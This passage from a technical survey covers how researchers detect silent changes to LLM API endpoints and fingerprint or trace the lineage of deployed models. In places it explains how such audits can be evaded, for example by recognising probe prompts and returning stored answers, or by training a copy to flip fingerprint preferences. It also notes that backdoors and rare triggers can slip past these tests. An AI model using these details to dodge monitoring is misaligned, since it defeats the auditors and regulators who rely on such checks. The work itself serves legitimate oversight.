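The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from seven providers, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2, while OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with published weights, which users might expect to stay the same. Two of the 37 were probably duplicates, since the same changes appeared on both the free and paid versions of an endpoint.

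Nobody outside the providers knows how many of these alarms were correct. Chauvin and colleagues asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, but xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The number of missed changes is also unknown and could be large. $S$ reaches 1.0 only if the average token's probability changes by a factor of about 2.7, so the field study was much less sensitive than the laboratory tests.

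Comparing each day with the day before can also miss a gradual change. If a provider moves another 1% of its traffic to a new model every day, consecutive days will look almost the same, even though the new model will handle all the traffic after 100 days. Comparing each day with a fixed baseline would show the growing difference.

Faults that affect few requests are hard to catch with hourly checks. While Anthropic was misrouting 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, a random sample of 24 requests had about an 18% chance of including a misrouted one. A provider could also hide changes by recognizing the repeated "x" and returning stored logprobs. Some providers don't allow very short answers. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

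### Allowing for changes that don't matter

A sensitive monitor will raise an alarm over a harmless hardware change, but a regulator who has certified a model may only want to know whether a particular behavior, such as the toxicity of its answers, has changed by more than an acceptable amount. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for this purpose that can run indefinitely while keeping its false-positive rate within a set limit.

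The tester needs a scoring function that rates each answer from 0 to 1, and a tolerance $\varepsilon$ for how far the distribution of scores may move. The null hypothesis is that it has moved by no more than $\varepsilon$. The test works like a series of bets against this hypothesis. The tester starts with an imaginary fortune of $W_0=1$ and sends each new prompt to both the original model and the current one. If their answers score $b_t$ and $b'_t$, the fortune becomes

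$$W_t=W_{t-1}\cdot\frac{1+\phi(b_t)-\phi(b'_t)}{e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

$\phi$ is a small neural network that learns from earlier scores to give higher values to scores typical of the original model. Its output stays between −1/2 and 1/2. Richter and colleagues define the distance between the two models as the largest average value of $\phi(b)-\phi(b')$ that any such network can achieve. If this distance is at most $\varepsilon$, the numerator averages at most $1+\varepsilon$, which is no more than $e^\varepsilon$, so the fortune does not grow on average.

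By Ville's inequality, the fortune then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore check it after every prompt and raise an alarm if it reaches 20, and the chance of a false alarm over the whole period is still at most 5%. Suppose $\phi(b_t)-\phi(b'_t)$ is 0.1 on every prompt. The fortune passes 20 after 32 prompts with no tolerance, and after 67 with a tolerance of 0.05. With a tolerance of 0.1 or more, the fortune shrinks and the test never raises an alarm.

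This distance can't exceed the average-prompt distance between the models' answers, because it uses only scores and limits the functions the network can apply to them. A small value therefore doesn't rule out other differences between the models.

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B to remove their safety training, saved ten versions of each, and tested for any change in toxicity. For Llama, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time, using up to 2,000 answers. When they compared each original model with itself, the test raised false alarms less than 5% of the time across 4,000 answers.

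Another experiment showed how to choose the tolerance. Changing Llama's sampling settings moved its toxicity scores by a distance of 0.0038, which the researchers adopted as the limit for a strict audit. They then fine-tuned five versions of Llama, each on a different group of tasks with no obvious connection to safety. The strict audit detected all five every time. The most toxic version was fine-tuned to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences. It was more toxic than a version of Llama deliberately trained to refuse less.

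The tolerance is only as reliable as the distance estimates it is based on. For one of the five models, the test raised an alarm in 3 of 24 runs at tolerances that were supposed to be just large enough to allow the change. The test also needs answers from the original model, so a tester who expects to lose access to that model has to store enough answers in advance. Richter and colleagues warn that the test isn't meant for isolated changes such as backdoors, which may never show up on general prompts.

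### Monitoring with 800 short requests

Many endpoints don't return logprobs. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* describes Stability Monitor, a system that needs only the text of the answers. Every few hours it sends 800 short requests, repeating each prompt in a fixed set many times. It converts the first token of each answer into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Together, these vectors form the endpoint's fingerprint.

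To compare two fingerprints, the system calculates the energy distance for each prompt and adds up the results. If $X$ and $X'$ are random vectors from the old fingerprint, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are random vectors from the new one, the energy distance is

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\|-\mathbb{E}\|X-X'\|-\mathbb{E}\|Y-Y'\|.$$

The distance is zero when the two distributions are the same, and a permutation test gives a p-value. The system compares every new fingerprint with the same baseline and combines the p-values over time, using the same kind of betting argument as Richter and colleagues, so weak evidence can build up over several days. After an alarm, the latest fingerprint becomes the new baseline.

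Stability Monitor's developers tested it on their own server by changing the model family, version, inference software, numerical precision and temperature. It caught almost every change with the next fingerprint, including quantization of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to 8 bits. The exception was a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, which took 18 fingerprints to detect. There were no false alarms, though a private test server may be steadier than a commercial one under changing load.

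In November 2025, the system monitored several providers of Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot's own endpoint never triggered an alarm, while almost every new fingerprint from the provider DeepInfra did. Constant alarms may mean that a provider keeps making changes or that it spreads requests over servers that behave differently. They also make the monitor useless for spotting further changes on that endpoint.

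Running the system every four hours takes 4,800 requests a day, compared with 24 for hourly logprob tracking. A tester without logprobs can use fewer requests by searching for prompts on which the model splits its probability almost evenly between two tokens.

### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm shows that the outputs have changed but not why. In December 2025, Stability Monitor flagged an endpoint run by the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to a different hardware supplier after a machine failed. Chauvin and colleagues found a change at the provider Chutes that replaced the tokens but left their probabilities the same. They suspect a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens. To an outside observer, either event could look like a new round of fine-tuning.

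The size of the test statistic is also a poor guide to harm. A new chip may shift every logprob slightly without making any answer worse. Anthropic's request for shorter answers in Claude Code looked harmless and passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of evaluations later found a 3% drop on one of them. A tester who gets an alarm should first collect new answers to confirm it, then rerun the evaluations that matter for the intended use. Stored answers from before the change are valuable then, because the old version may no longer be available.

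A monitor that always sends the same prompt will miss restrictions that apply only to other topics. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that lowered the quality of its answers to some requests about developing frontier language models. The company had said the safeguard "will not be visible to the user", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. After researchers protested, Anthropic apologized and made the safeguard visible, Fortune (2026) reported. Hourly requests containing only the letter "x" would not have triggered it, so a tester would have had to ask for help with training a language model.

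## Prompts on which two answers are tied

Logprob tracking works with almost any prompt, but a tester who sees only text has to choose prompts more carefully. At temperature 0, a model returns its highest-scoring token, so a small change to the model changes the answer only if another token overtakes that one. *Vega-Fafnir* (Khan and Kumar R, 2026) recorded the gap between the two highest logits at 18,689 positions in Qwen3-0.6B's answers and found a median of 3.12. An update that moves logits by only a few hundredths would leave the token at a typical position unchanged, however often the tester asks.

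Border inputs are prompts on which two or more tokens tie for the highest score. The model returns each tied token some of the time, but a tiny shift in the scores can make it return only one of them. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) proved that at low temperatures, a model's output is extremely sensitive to small changes in the model on these prompts and almost insensitive on all others. They also built a monitor that uses border inputs, called Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT). It needs only the text of the answers.

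### Why a low temperature helps only at a tie

Suppose only two tokens matter on a prompt, and the first leads by a logit gap of $g$. At temperature $T$, the softmax gives the first token a probability of $1/(1+e^{-g/T})$. Suppose an update then widens the gap by 0.01. The table shows the first token's probability before and after the update, and how many answers a tester who knows both probabilities needs to detect the update with 95% power and a 5% false-positive rate.

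| Temperature | Tied tokens ($g=0$) | Answers needed | One token ahead ($g=1$) | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% to 50.25% | 430,000 | 73.1% to 73.3% | 550,000 |
| 0.1 | 50% to 52.5% | 4,300 | 99.9955% to 99.9959% | 25 million |
| 0.01 | 50% to 73% | 45 | no visible change | more than $10^{43}$ |
| 0.001 | 50% to 99.995% | 5 | no visible change | more than $10^{400}$ |

At temperature 1, the two prompts are about equally bad at telling the models apart. Lowering the temperature magnifies every difference between logits. This helps on the tied prompt, where the two answers stay equally likely until the update breaks the tie. On the other prompt, the leading token soon has nearly all the probability, so widening its lead barely changes the output.

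### The phase transition

The general result covers any number of tokens and any small change to the weights. The change is $\varepsilon h$, where $h$ is its direction in the space of all weights and $\varepsilon$ is its size. The Jacobian $J$ is the table of rates at which each token's probability changes with each weight. The signal is the resulting change in the probabilities, which is about $\varepsilon Jh$.

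The noise comes from random sampling. In $n$ answers, the observed frequencies vary around the true probabilities $p$ with covariance $F/n$, where $F=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}$. For a single token, this is the familiar $p(1-p)/n$. The inverse of $F$ is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely each answer pins down the probabilities. (The calculation leaves out one token, whose probability follows from the others, because $F$ would otherwise have no inverse.) Combining signal and noise gives

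$$\mathrm{SNR}^2(h)=h^{\top}J^{\top}F^{-1}Jh.$$

This ratio alone determines how well the best possible test can do. For small changes and many answers, a test with false-positive rate $\alpha$ misses the change with probability close to

$$\Phi\bigl(Q_\alpha-\varepsilon\sqrt{n}\,\mathrm{SNR}(h)\bigr),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $Q_\alpha$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$. The number of answers needed is therefore proportional to $1/\mathrm{SNR}^2$.

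In a language model, the softmax simplifies the ratio. Let $v_i$ be the rate at which token $i$'s logit moves as the weights change in direction $h$. Then

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2(h)=\frac{1}{T^2}\,\mathrm{Var}_{i\sim p}(v_i),$$

where the variance weights each token by its probability at temperature $T$. With two tokens, the variance is $p(1-p)(v_1-v_2)^2$. Moving all the logits by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, which is why only differences between the $v_i$ matter.

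As $T$ falls toward zero, $1/T^2$ grows without limit, so the limit of the ratio depends on the variance. If one token leads the next by a gap $\Delta$, the total probability of the other tokens shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\Delta/T}$, and so does the variance. This shrinks much faster than $1/T^2$ grows, so the ratio goes to zero. If $k\ge 2$ tokens tie for the lead, each one's probability approaches $1/k$ and the variance approaches a fixed value. The ratio then goes to infinity, unless the change moves all the tied logits equally, which a random change has zero probability of doing. Chauvin and colleagues call this split a phase transition.

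### Why exact ties occur

Two logits can tie exactly because computers round them. If logits could take any real value, a tie would have probability zero. Many servers use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps eight significant bits. Between 16 and 32, the numbers it can represent are 0.125 apart, so exact logits of 19.98 and 20.03 both become 20. Khan and Kumar R found exact ties at 1.5% of positions.

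Rounding causes the ties, but server noise makes the answers vary. At temperature 0, software typically settles a tie by a fixed rule and would otherwise pick the same token every time. When Khan and Kumar R processed 150 prompts in batches of four instead of one at a time, 69% of the answers changed within 128 tokens. No answers changed when they reran 60 of the prompts one at a time. They also tried padding the prompts and having the model check several guessed tokens at once. Across all three variations, 39% of the answers that changed first diverged at an exact tie, and none first diverged where the gap was above 0.375.

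In practice, a border input is a prompt on which the top logits differ by less than the server's noise. This noise acts much like the temperature in the theorem. It never falls to zero on a busy server, so very small changes remain undetectable even on the best prompts.

An endpoint with very steady arithmetic may have no usable border inputs. This could explain why DeepSeek's own endpoint for DeepSeek V3.2 gave none in 6,000 requests, while four other providers of the same model each gave at least two dozen.

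### Finding border inputs and checking them

In B3IT, the tester finds border inputs by sending random single-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that get more than one answer. Two requests per prompt would reveal half of all evenly tied prompts, and three reveal three-quarters. If a fraction $f$ of prompts are tied, both options therefore take $4/f$ requests on average per border input found. With three requests, the average falls slightly, to $4/f-2/3$, if the tester skips the third whenever the first two answers differ.

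In laboratory tests, Chauvin and colleagues tried 20,000 prompts on each of nine open models and found between 105 and 1,182 border inputs per model, or one for every 50 to 570 requests.

The tester then sends each of five border inputs 50 times and records the answers as a reference. Each later check collects three new answers per input, or 15 in total.

The simplest test would raise an alarm whenever a token appears in one set of answers but not the other. It would almost never miss a tie that has collapsed to one token, because 50 reference answers are nearly certain to include both. But three answers drawn from an unchanged two-way tie are all the same token a quarter of the time, so the false-positive rate would be 25% with one prompt and $1-0.75^5$, or 76%, with five. Drawing ten answers per prompt would lower the five-prompt rate to about 1%, but each check would need more than three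 times as many answers.

The experiments therefore use a graded score, the total variation distance (TV) between the reference answers and the new ones, averaged over the five prompts. For an evenly split reference, three identical answers give a TV of 1/2, and a two-to-one split gives 1/6. An unchanged endpoint scores 0.25 on average, and one that has lost all five ties scores 0.5. An unchanged endpoint gives three identical answers on all five prompts once in $4^5=1{,}024$ checks, so an alarm at 0.5 has a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. Lowering the threshold to allow for one remaining tie raises the rate to 1.6%.

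### Results in the laboratory and on commercial endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on TinyChange, the benchmark of slightly altered models. It reached a ROC AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. For the same money, the next-best black-box method, a version of Model Equality Testing run at temperature 0, scored 0.61, and reaching 0.88 with that method cost $67 a year. B3IT scored 0.87 even on models fine-tuned for a single step, and its overall performance was close to that of logprob tracking. Ten answers to each of five prompts gave better results than fifty answers to one.

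An hourly monitor with an AUC of 0.9 would still make frequent mistakes, so it should raise an alarm only when several checks agree.

The researchers searched 131 endpoints from 34 providers for border inputs. Using 1,000 prompts per endpoint, they found at least one on 73% of the endpoints, and using 2,000 they found at least one on 76%. The figure rose to 78% when they included endpoints that answer only after some reasoning. The full method needs five border inputs, which 69% of the endpoints had. The sample left out endpoints that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, so these results may not apply to the most expensive models.

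Before that survey, the researchers had monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days. They reported a change only if the average TV stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this condition. One was Together AI's endpoint for Mistral 7B. Together's public changelog shows that the company began redirecting requests for that model to Ministral 3 14B on January 29, 2026. Two others served a DeepSeek model that Together had also redirected that month, so their providers may have made a similar swap.

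Eight changes in 23 days would be about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier logprob study. The two studies used different endpoints and thresholds, so this doesn't show that changes have become more common. The daily monitor may also have missed subtle updates. When the output collapses onto one of two evenly tied tokens, the TV rises only to about 0.5, while a new model that gives different answers can push it close to 1. Monitoring these endpoints hourly would cost an average of $0.52 each per year, and finding the border inputs cost less than half a cent per endpoint.

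### Border inputs belong to one endpoint

If a prompt is a border input on one endpoint, its odds of being one on another endpoint serving the same model are 2.40 times those of other prompts (95% confidence interval 2.12 to 2.72). Between endpoints serving different models, the ratio is only 1.07. Shared weights produce near-ties between the same tokens, though differences in precision, software or chips can still break them. There is no particular reason for a different model to have a near-tie on the same prompt.

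Even 2.40 is too low for testers to reuse prompts across endpoints. If 2% of all prompts are border inputs on the second provider's endpoint, only about 5% of the border inputs found on the first will also be border inputs on the second. Testers have to search each endpoint separately and, as *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* points out, may have to search again after every change.

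Border inputs are also a poor way to check whether a reseller serves the model it names, because two honest providers can give different answers to them. The monitor compares an endpoint only with its own past, so it won't detect an endpoint that has served the wrong model from the start. *KBF* (2026), which tests a different method for auditing resellers, excludes B3IT from its experiments for this reason.

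### Where the method fails

B3IT needs a temperature near zero, because tied prompts lose almost all of their advantage at temperature 1. Some of the newest APIs no longer allow such a low temperature, and other endpoints accept the setting but ignore it. *API-TAIL* (2026) identified at least three endpoints that ignore it for Google's Gemma 4 31B by comparing answers to 20 prompts at temperatures 0 and 1. On these endpoints, many ordinary prompts would get varied answers, and the search would misclassify those prompts as border inputs. A tester should therefore run a similar comparison first.

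Hidden reasoning is another obstacle. In the survey, two Amazon Bedrock endpoints for OpenAI's gpt-oss models reasoned before answering but did not return the reasoning, so the researchers could not see the first token. If an API returns the reasoning, researchers can use its first word instead, though the extra tokens make each request more expensive.

The test uses only the first token, so it can miss faults that appear only in long answers. It may detect fine-tuning, but it won't find a rare trigger that the fine-tuning added.

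The sensitivity needed to detect a single step of fine-tuning also causes alarms over harmless changes. In *Vega-Fafnir*'s batching experiment, most answers changed even though the weights stayed the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that 32-bit arithmetic removes nearly all of the variation that different chips and batch sizes cause at temperature 0. Switching to 32-bit arithmetic would make a provider's answers more consistent, but it would probably also eliminate most of its border inputs and set off an alarm.

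### Designing prompts from the weights

A developer who has the weights can design sensitive prompts instead of searching at random. Earlier researchers did this for image classifiers, using images close to the boundary between two labels. *ESF* (Bai, Hu et al., 2025) adapted the idea to language models. A model's last layer multiplies a vector $r$ by a weight matrix $W$ to produce the logits, so a change $\Delta W$ moves the logits by $\Delta W\,r$, and a longer $r$ makes the effect larger. ESF adjusts a prompt step by step to make $r$ as long as possible, and proves, under some assumptions, that this also makes the output more sensitive to changes in earlier layers.

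For each prompt, the developer stores the 50 most likely first tokens. Anyone can then query the deployed model and report tampering if its first token is not on the list. This works at ordinary temperatures, unlike B3IT. Sampling causes no false alarms as long as the provider draws only from the top 50 tokens.

With five prompts, ESF detected at least 99.2% of altered models in every category, including models with planted backdoors and models quantized to 8 bits. With one prompt, the lowest detection rate for any category was 43.4%. These results aren't comparable with B3IT's, because ESF's fine-tuned models were trained on 5,000 examples and TinyChange includes much smaller changes.

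ESF's prompts look like gibberish, so a dishonest provider could recognize them and answer them with the original model. When Bai and colleagues made the prompts resemble ordinary text, the detection rate with five prompts fell to 93.4%. B3IT's repeated one-token requests would also be easy to spot.

Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *RESF*, start from the Fisher information, as the border-input theorem does, but look for prompts where the original model is almost certain of its answer and that certainty falls steeply when the weights change. A single unexpected token is then strong evidence of a change, whereas a border input produces varied answers even from an unchanged model. With five such prompts, they detected up to 98.8% of models altered by light LoRA fine-tuning.

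RESF also checks whether a new temperature could explain the answers. Changing the temperature raises every token's probability to the same power and rescales the results to add up to 1. If no single power fits the observed frequencies, the weights have probably changed.

*TRAP* (Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues, 2024) uses access to the weights for the opposite purpose, to find prompts that keep working after small changes to the model. Each prompt asks for a random number and includes a string of tokens optimized to make one particular model answer, say, 314. Other models still pick numbers more or less arbitrarily. A single answer identified the target model more than 95% of the time, with a false-positive rate below 0.2%. Such a prompt can identify a model after minor modifications, so it is unsuitable for detecting those modifications.

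## Identifying an unknown model by its answers

Companies often don't disclose which model runs behind their chatbot. A security tester may want to identify it because many attacks work best on one particular model. A developer may suspect that a competitor is running a fine-tuned copy of the developer's model in violation of the license. Both need a fingerprint, a set of prompts and answers that identifies the model or the one it was derived from.

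A fingerprint must still identify a model after a company fine-tunes it, quantizes it or adds a system prompt, which are changes that a monitor is meant to detect. The table shows the percentage of "yes" answers from each model on two yes-or-no prompts.

| Prompt | Model A | Fine-tuned copy of A | Unrelated model B | TV, A to its copy | TV, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 92% | 10% | 0.03 | 0.85 |
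| 2 | 50% | 95% | 55% | 0.45 | 0.05 |

Prompt 1 is good for identifying a model because the copy still answers like A and B does not. Prompt 2, which resembles a border input, would reveal the fine-tuning after a few answers, but a tester who used it to identify a model would mistake B for A.

Unlike a watermark, which the developer must add beforehand, a fingerprint relies on patterns a model already has, so a tester can take one after the model's release.

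### Eight questions and a trained classifier

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) built *LLMmap*, a fingerprinting tool that needs only the text of eight answers. They looked for questions that different models answer differently but that each model answers similarly whatever its settings.

Asking a model for its name is unreliable. SOLAR 10.7B identified itself as GPT-3, and Qwen2 7B named DeepMind as its creator. Such mistakes usually happen because developers train models on other models' outputs. A wrong answer is still useful if the model gives it consistently, and "Who created you?" was one of the better questions. Harmful requests also work well, because models refuse them under almost any system prompt but word their refusals differently.

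The researchers chose eight questions that work well together from about 50 candidates, using a greedy search, which improves a set one step at a time. A small neural network takes the embeddings of all eight questions and answers and assigns a probability to each of 42 models. The researchers trained it on 75 sets of answers per model, collected with varying temperatures and system prompts. Some prompts also included retrieved documents or instructions to reason step by step.

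The network identified the right model 95.3% of the time on settings and system prompts that were not in its training data. It was right 90% of the time with only three questions, compared with 2.4% for random guessing. It did worst on Llama 3 70B, which it sometimes confused with Smaug, a fine-tuned version of the same model. That confusion would be useful to a developer looking for copies of Llama.

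*Attacks & Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting* (Kurian, Holland and Oesch, 2025) used reinforcement learning to choose the questions. A program picks questions one at a time from a pool of 50. When it stops, LLMmap's network trains from scratch on the answers to the chosen questions. The program's reward rises with the network's accuracy and falls if the program has used too many questions.

The program selected three questions, which correctly identified nine small open models in 169 of 180 attempts (93.9%). Three random questions from the same pool identified them in 148 attempts (82.2%). The largest gain was on SmolLM2, where correct identifications rose from 5 to 13 out of 20. These results don't show that three questions can replace LLMmap's eight, because the experiment covered only nine models and varied the sampling settings but not the system prompt.

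### When the true model is not on the list

LLMmap's 95.3% accuracy is a closed-set result, meaning the unknown model was always one of the 42 on its list. A closed-set classifier divides all the probability among the models on its list, so it always picks one of them, even when the true model is absent.

It can also give a wrong answer with high confidence. Suppose a classifier can choose only between models A and B, but the answers come from a third model, C. If the classifier's scores are 1 for A and −4 for B, the softmax gives A a probability of 99.3%. This shows only that A fits much better than B, and A may still fit badly. The same caution applies to the audit of shadow APIs described earlier, which used LLMmap as its fingerprint test.

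Open-set identification allows the answer "none of these". For this, Pasquini and colleagues trained a second network that turns the eight answers into a signature of 384 numbers. They trained it to produce similar signatures for the same model under different settings and dissimilar signatures for different models. The tester then looks for the closest signature in a database, and can add new models to it without retraining the network.

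This version was right 91% of the time for models used in its training, and 81% of the time for models that the researchers added only to the database. Another classifier predicts whether the unknown model is in the database, and was right about 82% of the time.

### Starting from the unknown model's own answer

A long system prompt can affect an answer more than the question does. The method in *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026), which needs only text, deals with this by showing the candidate models what the unknown service has written.

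A helper model first writes a question that suits the service, such as a product comparison for a shopping assistant. The question has to be specific enough that a model answers it similarly each time, but not so easy that all models answer it alike. After the service has answered, the tester compares it with each candidate in three ways:

- **Direct probing:** the candidate answers the same question.
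- **Continuation probing:** the tester cuts the service's answer at three points and asks the candidate to continue from each. The right candidate should write something close to the original text.
- **Follow-up probing:** the helper model writes a second question about the answer. The service and the candidate both reply to it after reading the first exchange.

The service's answer contains traces of its hidden system prompt. Giving a candidate this answer therefore makes its context more similar to the service's, so the remaining differences depend more on the model. The tester scores each pair of texts by the similarity of their embeddings and by the short word sequences they share, then adds up the scores and names the candidate with the highest total.

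Li and colleagues tested 12 models under 18 system prompts, with 27 candidates. With three initial questions, or six requests to the service, their method ranked the right model first in 80.6% of cases and in the top three in 90.3%. With one initial question, accuracy was between 56% and 66%. LLMmap was right in 36.6% of the same cases.

Part of that gap comes from the reference answers. LLMmap scored 36.6% with references collected under one general system prompt. When it had references from all the other system prompts and only 12 candidates, its accuracy rose to 57.4%, compared with 87.0% for AdaptPrint. AdaptPrint requires more work from the tester, since each initial question takes five requests to every candidate, but the total cost averaged only $0.044 per unknown service.

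AdaptPrint's questions are also less likely to trigger a service's filters. A jailbreak detector flagged four of LLMmap's eight questions and none of AdaptPrint's 48.

In open-set identification, where the unknown model may not be on the list of candidates, the tester accepts the best candidate only if it beats the runner-up by a minimum margin. With a larger margin, the tester rejects more models that are not on the list, but also more correct identifications. If the list contains closely related models, such as two versions of the same model, they may score almost equally well, and the tester will then reject a correct identification.

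### Telling apart configurations of one model

A fingerprint that ignores changes to a model is less useful to a regulator who has tested one configuration and wants to know whether a provider is still using it. LLMmap usually identifies a model as the original even after someone has edited its weights to remove its safety behavior. *FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a fingerprint that distinguishes instances, each defined as a model with particular weights, system prompt and sampling settings.

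The tester asks the model for a random sequence made up of two words, such as "car" and "sun", and converts the answer into zeros and ones. Language models are bad at producing random sequences. For most word pairs, fewer than a quarter of the positions had one word at most twice as probable as the other, so the sequence depends more on the model's biases than on chance. Those biases change with the system prompt, the temperature and the numerical precision.

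A program then computes 57 statistics for each sequence, 31 of them from a standard set of tests for random number generators. A classifier made of decision trees uses these statistics to predict the underlying model, and a second classifier predicts which of that model's instances produced the sequence. Both are trained on about 300 sequences per instance.

In a test on 237 instances of 25 open models, FLIPS identified the right instance 77% of the time with 32 text-only requests and 60% of the time with eight. A version of LLMmap retrained on the same instances reached at most 33% with up to eight requests.

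FLIPS rarely mistook one underlying model for another. Most of its errors involved the system prompt or the level of quantization. Its recognition rate was 86% for a system prompt designed to make models harmful, but only 57% for one that gave the model a conservative persona and 55% for one that gave it a liberal persona.

FLIPS was much weaker in the open-set test, where 10% of the instances were missing from the reference set. It flagged 41% of the samples from missing instances, and only 23% of its flags were correct. For 91% of those samples, the closest known instance differed from the true one in only one attribute, such as temperature. A regulator can use FLIPS to recognize a configuration already on file, but not to establish that one is new.

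### Testing whether one model descends from another

A developer who suspects copying wants to know whether one model, the suspect, was derived from another, the source. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, count a suspect as derived if it inherits a substantial portion of the source's learned weights. They cite a case in which fingerprinting helped reveal that a Stanford student group had plagiarized a model called MiniCPM.

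Methods built to name a model from a list can do poorly at identifying a suspect model's parent. When *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested one such method, LLMmap, on 22 suspects, it ranked the right parent first for only five of them and in the top three for 11.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, developed a method called LLMPrint for developers who have the source's weights. Each prompt asks for a random word and ends with a string of tokens optimized to make the source slightly prefer one chosen token, $w^+$, over another, $w^-$. If $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the logits of the two tokens, the optimization minimizes

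$$-\log\sigma(z^+-z^-)+\alpha\,|z^+-z^-|,$$

where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, plus a penalty if other tokens become too likely. The first term favors a large gap between the tokens and the second a small one. For $\alpha$ below 1/2, the two balance at a gap of $\ln((1-\alpha)/\alpha)$, which is about 2.2 when $\alpha$ is 0.1. A small gap makes it unlikely that unrelated models will share all the preferences. Fine-tuning may reverse some of them, but with about 300 prompts, a derived model should still keep most.

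The tester counts how many of the preferences the suspect shares. Unrelated models also share some by chance, so the tester first measures a group of them and sets the threshold a set number of standard deviations above their average. If they share 52% on average, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, a threshold three standard deviations higher is 64%. The test takes one request per prompt if logprobs are available, or about 100 per prompt (30,000 in total) if the tester has only text.

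Hu and colleagues tested five source models and 693 fine-tuned or quantized suspect models. LLMPrint detected between 81% and 98% of derived models from text alone, depending on the source and the type of change, and flagged at most 1.5% of unrelated ones. It detected 94% of the fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, with no false alarms. TRAP, an earlier method that makes a model answer with a chosen number, detected 60% and wrongly flagged half of the unrelated models.

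The fine-tuned models that LLMPrint missed had often become much worse at general tasks. The LLMPrint paper attributes the misses to this decline rather than to the fingerprint, but the test should still identify these models as copies. Someone who knows the prompts and token pairs can also evade the test by training a copy to reverse its preferences between the paired tokens.

### Comparing how answers change

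Two unrelated models may give similar answers because both are right. Two recent methods therefore compare how each model's answers change when the tester alters the prompt. Both methods need only text and use 200 requests per model.

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, call their version ZeroPrint. The tester takes two code-completion prompts and makes four variants of each by replacing words with similar ones. All ten prompts go to the model 20 times, and an embedding model converts the prompts and answers into vectors. The fingerprint is a matrix $J$ that predicts the change in the answer, $\Delta y$, from the change in the prompt, $\Delta x$. For each original prompt, the tester finds the $J$ that minimizes

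$$\sum_j\|\Delta y_j-J\,\Delta x_j\|^2+\alpha\|J\|^2.$$

The second term is needed because four variants are far too few to determine a large matrix, and it keeps the entries small. The tester averages each model's matrices over the original prompts and measures the correlation between the two averages.

Shao and colleagues justify this with a theorem about a single artificial neuron. Under some approximations, the rate at which the neuron's output changes with its input carries more information about its weight than the output itself does. The theorem doesn't fully explain the method, because the tester calculates $J$ from the answers, and $J$ can't contain information that the answers lack. More likely, $J$ helps because it removes what unrelated models' answers have in common.

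Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPrint*, skip the matrix. They take four code-completion prompts and make four misspelled variants of each by swapping neighboring letters. They sample ten answers per prompt and average their embeddings. Each variant then gives a vector $r_i$, which points from the average answer to the original prompt toward the average answer to the variant, scaled to length 1. If $\bar r$ is the average of a model's $K=16$ vectors, the similarity between source $S$ and suspect $T$ is

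$$\tau=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}(r_i^S-\bar r^S)\cdot(r_i^T-\bar r^T).$$

Suppose there are two variants, and the source's answers change in the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). A suspect with the same two changes scores 0.5. A suspect whose answers move in the direction (1, 0) both times scores 0, because it reacts the same way to every misspelling. Without subtracting the averages, the two suspects would score 1 and 0.5, so both would look similar to the source.

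Researchers have compared these methods on LeaFBench, a benchmark that Shao, Li and colleagues built from seven foundation models. It contains 149 models and configurations, covering 13 kinds of change such as fine-tuning, merging and new system prompts. The last column shows the share of derived models that each method detects when it wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models.

| Method | Access to the suspect | ROC AUC | Derived models detected |
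|---|---|---|---|
| REEF | weights and internal activity | 0.896 | 63% |
| LLM DNA with a trained classifier | text | 0.806 | 29% |
| SetPrint | text | 0.776 | 40% |
| ZeroPrint | text | 0.720 | 37% |
| TRAP | text | 0.712 | 23% |
| Model Equality Testing | text | 0.661 | 33% |
| LLMmap | text | 0.632 | 25% |

REEF compares the models' internal activity, and LLM DNA compares their answers to a common set of prompts. LLM DNA has the best AUC among the text-only methods, but SetPrint detects more copies at a low false-positive rate, which matters more when a false alarm could lead to a wrongful accusation. SetPrint still misses three copies in five. LLMPrint's results look much better, but they come from a different set of suspect models, which didn't include models with changes such as new system prompts.

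### A match as evidence of derivation

At the threshold in the table, SetPrint flags a derived model about 40 times as often as an unrelated one, so a match multiplies the odds of derivation by about 40. If a developer thinks a model is as likely as not to be derived, a match raises the probability to about 98%. If the developer scans 1,000 models of which ten are derived, the test will flag about four derived models and ten unrelated ones, so a flagged model has only a 29% chance of being derived. A non-match is weak evidence of independence, since it lowers the odds of derivation by only about 40%.

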